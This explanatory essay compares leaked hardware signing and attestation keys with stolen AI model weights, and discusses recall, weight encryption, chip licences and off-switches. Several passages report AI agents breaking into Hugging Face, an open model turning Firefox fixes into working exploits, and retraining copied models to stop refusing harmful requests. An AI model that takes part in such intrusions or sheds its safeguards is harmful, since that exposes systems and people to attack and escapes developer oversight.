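Companies that rent servers sometimes want proof that the data centre's owner can't read their data. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in encrypted memory and produce a report that describes the program and its protection. The processor signs the report with an attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified. A customer checks the signature before sending anything sensitive, such as the key that decrypts an AI model's weights.

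If somebody extracts an attestation key, they can sign a false report. The customer then believes the data is going into protected memory when it's going to an ordinary computer whose owner can read everything.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted such a key from an Intel server with equipment costing less than $1,000. Later that month, they and colleagues reported similar attacks on newer Intel and AMD servers with the latest type of memory, again for under $1,000. They could also forge evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode.

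Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop attackers who have physical access to the memory hardware, and neither planned a fix. That is a fair description of what they had offered, and it may satisfy customers who mainly fear hackers on the internet. It's less satisfying for customers who bought the protection because they didn't trust the data centre's owner, who has unrestricted physical access.

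Each processor has its own attestation key, so Intel or AMD can revoke a key once it knows an attacker has extracted it. But the attacker has no reason to publish the key, and a false report made with it looks the same as a true one. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular processors in buildings they trust, although they then have to trust the building's owner again.

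### When the mathematics weakens

A signing key can also fail without any leak or bug. In RSA, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anybody who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Finding them is easy for 3,233, which is 53 × 61, and gets harder as the number grows. But a key fixed in hardware can't be made longer, so it becomes easier to break as computers and factoring methods improve.

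Texas Instruments signed the operating system of its TI-83 Plus graphing calculator with a 512-bit RSA key. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, factored the key's public modulus on his home computer in 73 days, which gave him the signing key. Other enthusiasts pooled their computers and soon found the keys for more models. Texas Instruments sent legal notices to people who published the keys, but it could not lengthen the keys in calculators it had already sold.

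Keys of 1,024 bits are far harder to factor, but NIST told government users to stop signing with them after 2013. In November 2026, Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found both weaknesses within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring these keys in bulk.

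Televisions that use HDCP version 2 still rely on keys of this length. Somebody who factored a television's public key could, without opening the television, build a box that poses as it. The licensing body could revoke that television, but if factoring many keys became easy, the attacker could factor another television's key and use that instead.

The attacker could copy an existing television's identity but not create a new one, because the licensing body signs the televisions' certificates with a longer key. It is unclear how much each key would cost to factor.

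### Designs that limit a leak

In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) doubted that anyone can make a computer hack-proof when hackers physically possess it. He and Adam Shostack had written about this problem with smart cards in 1999. Manufacturers should therefore assume that someone will eventually break into a device, and try to limit what that person gains.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage if one is extracted. Sony didn't do this with the keys that its PSVR headset uses to prove to a console that it's genuine. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 5* found that all versions of the headset's main board shared the same keys, so anyone who extracted them from one headset could imitate any other. With separate keys, Sony could have blocked a copied headset without affecting the rest.

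If every unit has its own key, the factory must generate, install and track them all, and its key records become worth stealing. Separate keys also work badly for software that everyone receives. Keysight recommended that Sony consider a different encryption key for each console, and perhaps different software, but thought such a big change unlikely in the short term. Encrypting a 1 GB update separately for 10 million consoles would produce 10 million gigabytes of files. Sony could instead encrypt the update once and send each console the file's key, encrypted with that console's own key. But then anyone who broke a single console could decrypt the update and publish it.

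A manufacturer can also put several root keys in a chip. The chip stores a hash of each verification key, and if one signing key leaks, the manufacturer sends out an update signed with another. The update blows a fuse that permanently retires the first key. Four 32-byte hashes take up only 128 bytes. The main expense is keeping the signing keys in separate places with separate staff, so that a single burglary can't expose all four.

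Spare keys still leave several problems. A device that never receives the update keeps accepting the leaked key. Discs signed with the retired key stop working, the same problem Sony faced on the PlayStation 3. In a badly designed system, an attacker with the leaked key could retire the good keys first. Spare keys are also little help against a leak like the PS5's, because an attacker who can read one decryption key from a chip can usually read the others.

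The manufacturer can use the root key to sign only a few intermediate keys, which then sign the software. The root key can then stay offline in a safe, and the manufacturer can revoke an intermediate key that leaks. The device needs a record of revoked keys that an attacker can't replace with an older copy. Fuses can provide one, and the Nintendo Switch, like the Xbox 360, already uses them to block older firmware. But the number of fuses is limited, and if one blows by accident, the console may not start until Nintendo releases firmware that accounts for the extra blown fuse.

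Boot Guard also has an intermediate key level, but it didn't protect MSI because the stolen files included keys from both levels. An intermediate key is useful only if the manufacturer stores the root key separately.

The usual place to keep a signing key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without releasing the key. A module costs from several hundred dollars to tens of thousands, and the manufacturer also needs backups, staff and rules about who may sign. A module would have prevented thieves from copying MSI's keys along with its other files. A good one would also have generated proper random numbers for Sony's PlayStation 3 signatures. It would not have protected the HDCP master key, which anyone could calculate from the keys of enough televisions.

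A module also signs whatever an authorised user gives it. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to a product of the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed the signed product. The intruders didn't need to steal the signing key. The people who broke the Switch didn't need to steal one either, because its boot ROM could run their code before checking any signature.

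## Leaked keys compared with model weights already copied onto many machines

The weights of an AI model are a file of learned numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by its weights in many steps to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software that does this is ordinary and mostly free, but producing the weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

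Some developers keep their model weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Either kind of developer may later want a copy back, because someone stole it or because the developer regrets publishing it.

### What somebody with a copy has

A key is useful only because other people's devices respond to it. The key Hotz published had no effect until a PlayStation 3 accepted a signature made with it, and the HDCP master key can't produce a film unless a player sends one down the cable. Copied weights don't depend on anyone else's device. RAND lists only two other things a thief would need. They are the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which many employees know and the thief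 might be able to infer from the weights.

Copied weights are more like a decrypted film than like the HDCP key that protected it. Somebody who has recorded the decrypted film can play it on any computer, whatever happens to HDCP afterwards. Unlike most owners of a pirated film, somebody with a copied model can also usefully change it, for example by training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

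A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, says these options are "lost permanently" once the developer releases the weights. The developer also loses them permanently if a thief releases the weights.

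### Trying to revoke a file

Revoking a key requires a message that reaches the device, a device that acts on it, and a trusted key that authorises it. Suppose a developer learns that somebody has copied its model weights and publishes a signed notice withdrawing them. The computer running the copy never contacts the developer, so it doesn't receive the notice. Even if the computer's owner downloads the notice, no program on the computer checks the signature or acts on the notice, and the model keeps running.

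The developer could ask the makers of popular AI software to block the file. Their software would presumably recognise it by its hash, but slightly changing one of the model's billions of numbers gives the file a new hash without noticeably changing the model. Sony could rely on a list of approved programs' hashes because a PlayStation 3 rejects whatever Sony hasn't approved, whereas an ordinary computer runs whatever its owner gives it. The owner could also keep using an older version of the software.

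Sony regained control of most consoles because their owners wanted new games and online play, and HDCP's licensing body could introduce a new handshake in new televisions. An AI developer can keep a thief from getting its next model, but the stolen copy works as well as before and needs no updates.

The developer can't change the copy, but other people can prepare for it. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, programmers can look for those flaws and fix them first. This is the closest equivalent to Sony's firmware updates, except that the possible victims have to install the fixes, rather than the person with the copy.

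| | PlayStation 3 signing key | HDCP master key | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 20 bytes | 11,200 bytes | Gigabytes to terabytes |
| What it needs in order to work | A console that accepts it | A device that uses the old handshake | Enough ordinary computing power |
| What the owner could still change | Firmware, new games, online access, new consoles | New devices and new films | Nothing that the copy depends on |
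| What makes it less valuable | People stop using the console | People replace old equipment | Other models become better or cheaper |

### Leaked and withdrawn models

The best-known leak of model weights happened in early 2023, when Meta was giving its Llama model only to researchers who applied for it. A user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link that lets people download files in pieces from others who have them, so there was no central server to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* reported that somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's own project page to "save bandwidth". Within five months, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

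RAND describes Llama and a model from the French company Mistral as "irreversibly leaked", though it treats one of the two cases as debatable. The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024. The company's chief executive confirmed that it was genuine and blamed a customer's employee for the leak.

Developers have also tried to take back models they released on purpose. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open-weight model that generates realistic speech. In early September Microsoft disabled the project's page because people were using the model in ways the company had not intended. But the licence allowed copying, and other people kept the code and the weights of the largest version online.

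Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Linford (2026), in *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, reported that a scan of 3.27 million collections of files on the site found five models with hidden malware. Hugging Face disabled them, but by then they had been downloaded 2,428 times. This should be the easiest sort of recall, because nearly everyone who has such a file would want to delete it once they found out about the malware.

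Recall is harder when people want to keep the model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. Volunteers are also building archives in case hosts start to remove more. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' collection of 33 items totaling about 936 GB. Another archive, Pirate Face, advertises links to open models "that can never be taken down". This is an exaggeration, since a torrent stops working when the last person with the files stops sharing them, but a model's developer can't force everyone to stop.

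There seems to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing and publishing the complete weights of a leading closed model. In the closest incident in the news coverage, a group got unauthorised access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had been using the model continuously since its release, and that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Because the group was using the model on somebody else's servers, Anthropic could end the access once it found the route, which it could not have done if the group had copied the weights.

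In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 claimed in November 2026 to have part of an unfinished Anthropic model. According to the page, the model comes in 772 pieces totalling 7.72 terabytes, but the page's list of files includes only the first piece, which nobody could use on its own. The claim is unproven, and outsiders have nothing to compare the file with, whereas anyone with a television could test the HDCP master key. A complete copy of the model would be easier to judge because people could run it and see how good it was.

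Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

### What RAND advises after a theft

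RAND's 2024 report, the standard work on protecting model weights, is almost entirely about preventing theft. It says that planning how to limit the harm after a theft is important, but leaves this outside its scope. It also says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

The follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is also about prevention. It covers the methods used to build models, which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, while a developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers. But somebody who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them and could then use those methods in a new model, so even deleting every copy of the stolen file would not undo the theft.

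This emphasis on prevention is reasonable because a developer can do little afterwards. It could warn the companies and governments most at risk, tell them what the model is good at, and give them access to its best models so they can find their own weaknesses, but these steps would not recover the weights.

### A file too big for a message

Weights are easier to guard than keys in one respect, their size. A Sony employee once repeated the PlayStation 3 key on Twitter by accident, which nobody could do with a large model's weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes.

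Copying that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about six hours, so an alert security team has time to notice. RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 260 days, while the whole HDCP master table would take a tenth of a second. The principle is sound, but a real limit would have to be looser because a busy AI service sends out more than a megabit of answers every second.

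The large size of model weights matters less after a leak. Only one person has to get the weights out, and others can then share them by torrent, which was designed for big files.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. A data-centre chip with 288 gigabytes of memory holds about a tenth of Kimi K3, so somebody would need at least ten, at tens of thousands of dollars each. That person could halve the memory needed by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, or could rent the chips by the hour.

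A single task costs little on a model that companies offer openly. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt of up to 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from China, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model completed the attack. These prices are low partly because many customers share the same chips. A thief who ran a stolen model privately would pay more per token, though probably not enough to deter a government or a well-funded criminal group.

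### Does a copied model go out of date?

The HDCP master key has kept its value for sixteen years because new televisions still support the old handshake. Models lose their lead much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

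The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and only about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to AI's practical cost. One of their readers pointed out that real work also involves retries and human checking, which probably don't get cheaper as quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower but still very fast fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

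Suppose somebody steals a model that answers a certain type of question for a dollar. If the price of an equally good answer falls 13-fold a year, a newer model would charge 8 cents after one year and less than a cent after two. The stolen model's running cost would fall more slowly, because much of the saving comes from better models, and the stolen one gets cheaper only as chips and software improve.

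Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives Epoch AI's figures as one reason why the threat from open models is "not as large as it appears". Leading companies keep producing better and cheaper models, so few customers have a reason to stay with an old one. He seems to have had commercial competition in mind, and the argument is convincing in that context. If a company stole a rival's weights, its product would be good for a while but would then become outdated.

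Criminals are in a different position because the cheapest new models may be closed ones that monitor their users. They would compare a stolen model with the best open-weight model they could download, so the theft gives them an advantage only until open-weight models catch up. Several groups have estimated how long this takes:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months overall, as of May. In October it put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.
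- AISI measured four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability. It judged the model probably the best open-weight one at the time of its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It did not give the size of that gap in months.

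If these estimates are right, stealing a leading model gives a criminal a head start of perhaps four to ten months. The gap could widen again. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Governments might also persuade developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. A stolen model would then keep its advantage for much longer.

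Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

All this limits how much difference one theft makes, but it doesn't make the stolen model less capable. If the model can help somebody produce a dangerous virus, it can still do so after a better model comes out. The better model protects people only if somebody uses it to develop a vaccine, for example, and gets it to them. Falling costs increase the danger because more people can afford the same capability, with or without the stolen file.

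Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser shows why a model can be dangerous without being the best. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A better model helps Firefox's developers only if they find the flaws first or get the updates to users sooner.

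The same disagreement came up after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company had defended itself with an open model because restrictions on the commercial ones got in the way. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the exposed passwords on Hugging Face's own systems, The Next Web reported. Delangue argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

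Delangue's experience is good evidence that defenders benefit from models nobody can switch off or restrict. But Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, and Papadatos is probably right about hospitals. IT departments that take months to install an update will be exposed to old models as well as new ones.

### Encrypting the weights

Since nobody can recall an ordinary copy of a model's weights, some researchers want to prevent copies from working on their own. One method is to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside approved chips. The developer's server sends the decryption key only to a chip whose attestation report it accepts, and the chip decrypts the weights in protected memory.

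A thief who copied the encrypted file would have terabytes of useless data. The developer could also revoke a customer's access by refusing to send the key the next time the machine started. RAND recommended this kind of protection, called confidential computing, as an urgent priority. For the longer term, it proposed hardware that lets users query a model but never releases the weights, just as a hardware security module signs data without releasing the signing key.

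*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this is achievable on existing hardware. One of its examples is DistilLock, a system that runs a company's model in a protected area of the customer's device. The customer can use it to train a smaller model without seeing the original weights, and the company doesn't see the customer's data.

But the method relies on attestation keys, which researchers have already extracted from Intel and AMD servers. Someone with such a key could pose as an approved chip and ask for the decryption key. The developer could revoke that chip's attestation key, but by then the attacker would have the unencrypted weights and could post them anywhere. Film studios have the same problem with HDCP, since blocking a pirate's television doesn't delete the films it has already received.

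How well encryption protects model weights depends on where the chips are. A thief would have to get past guards to tamper with a server in the developer's own building, but a customer with a server on their own premises can spend months tampering with it in private, as console hackers do.

### Licences that chips check

Another proposal is to build chips that stop working without a licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes the licence as a signed authorisation with a budget and an expiry date, which the chip can check without a network connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of separate security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker couldn't bypass the check by disabling just one.

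The chip produces a nonce, a random number used only once. The licensing authority signs a licence that includes this number, and the chip checks the signature with a verification key fixed in its hardware. The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The authority revokes permission by not issuing the next licence. This is a better design than a revocation list, because the chip stops working if it receives no new licence, whereas an HDCP player keeps working if it never receives a new list.

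The weak point is the authority's signing key, which is a root key for every chip that trusts it. If it leaked, anybody could issue licences, and the authority would face Sony's problem with metldr on much more expensive hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent organisations to approve each licence, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough. It also suggests that future licences could limit a chip to particular weights. For this to work, the chip would have to reject every unlisted model, including harmless ones people had trained themselves, because a thief can easily alter a stolen file so that the chip doesn't recognise it.

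Encryption and licences wouldn't stop people from running plaintext weights that are already in circulation, because nearly every AI chip sold so far lacks these checks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that most hardware doesn't yet support full governance by the chip, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace older ones.

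### Limiting computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that limit how many calculations a chip can do before its owner has to ask a central authority for more. It describes this as a pause button that governments could press even after the chips were in use. Governments could also limit computing power without storing secrets in chips, by controlling who can buy the chips or by inspecting data centres.

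Limits like these work much better against training a new model than against running a copied one. A model does roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time does about 100 billion calculations per token. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, around the scale of recent leading models, therefore takes as much computing power as generating 10¹⁵ tokens, which is enough for a million copies of the model to each write 30 tokens a second for a year. A limit a thousand times lower would still let a thousand copies run at that speed for a year.

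A limit on computing power could still prevent harm that requires a thief to run millions of copies of a stolen model at once, but it would do little to prevent harm that one copy could cause.

### Who should be able to switch a model off?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents these mechanisms mainly as ways to enforce export controls, check what developers are doing without seeing their secrets, and support international agreements. For instance, chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle. Supporters don't claim that the mechanisms would recover leaked weights, and these benefits are substantial even if the mechanisms never stop a stolen model.

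Owners who keep their data centres off the internet for security may object to the off-switch design. Each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data to get a licence, and the owners may worry that it contains something secret. That is enough data to hide many signing keys, but far too little for a large model's weights.

A more serious objection is that whoever can revoke a model can also revoke it for bad reasons. AISI worries about the misuse of open-weight models, but it also lists as a benefit that providers can't change or withdraw them. A hospital that builds its records system on an open-weight model knows the model will still work if the developer goes bankrupt or gets into a dispute with the hospital's government. With licensed chips, the hospital would depend on an authority that might be in another country, and on that authority keeping its signing key safe.
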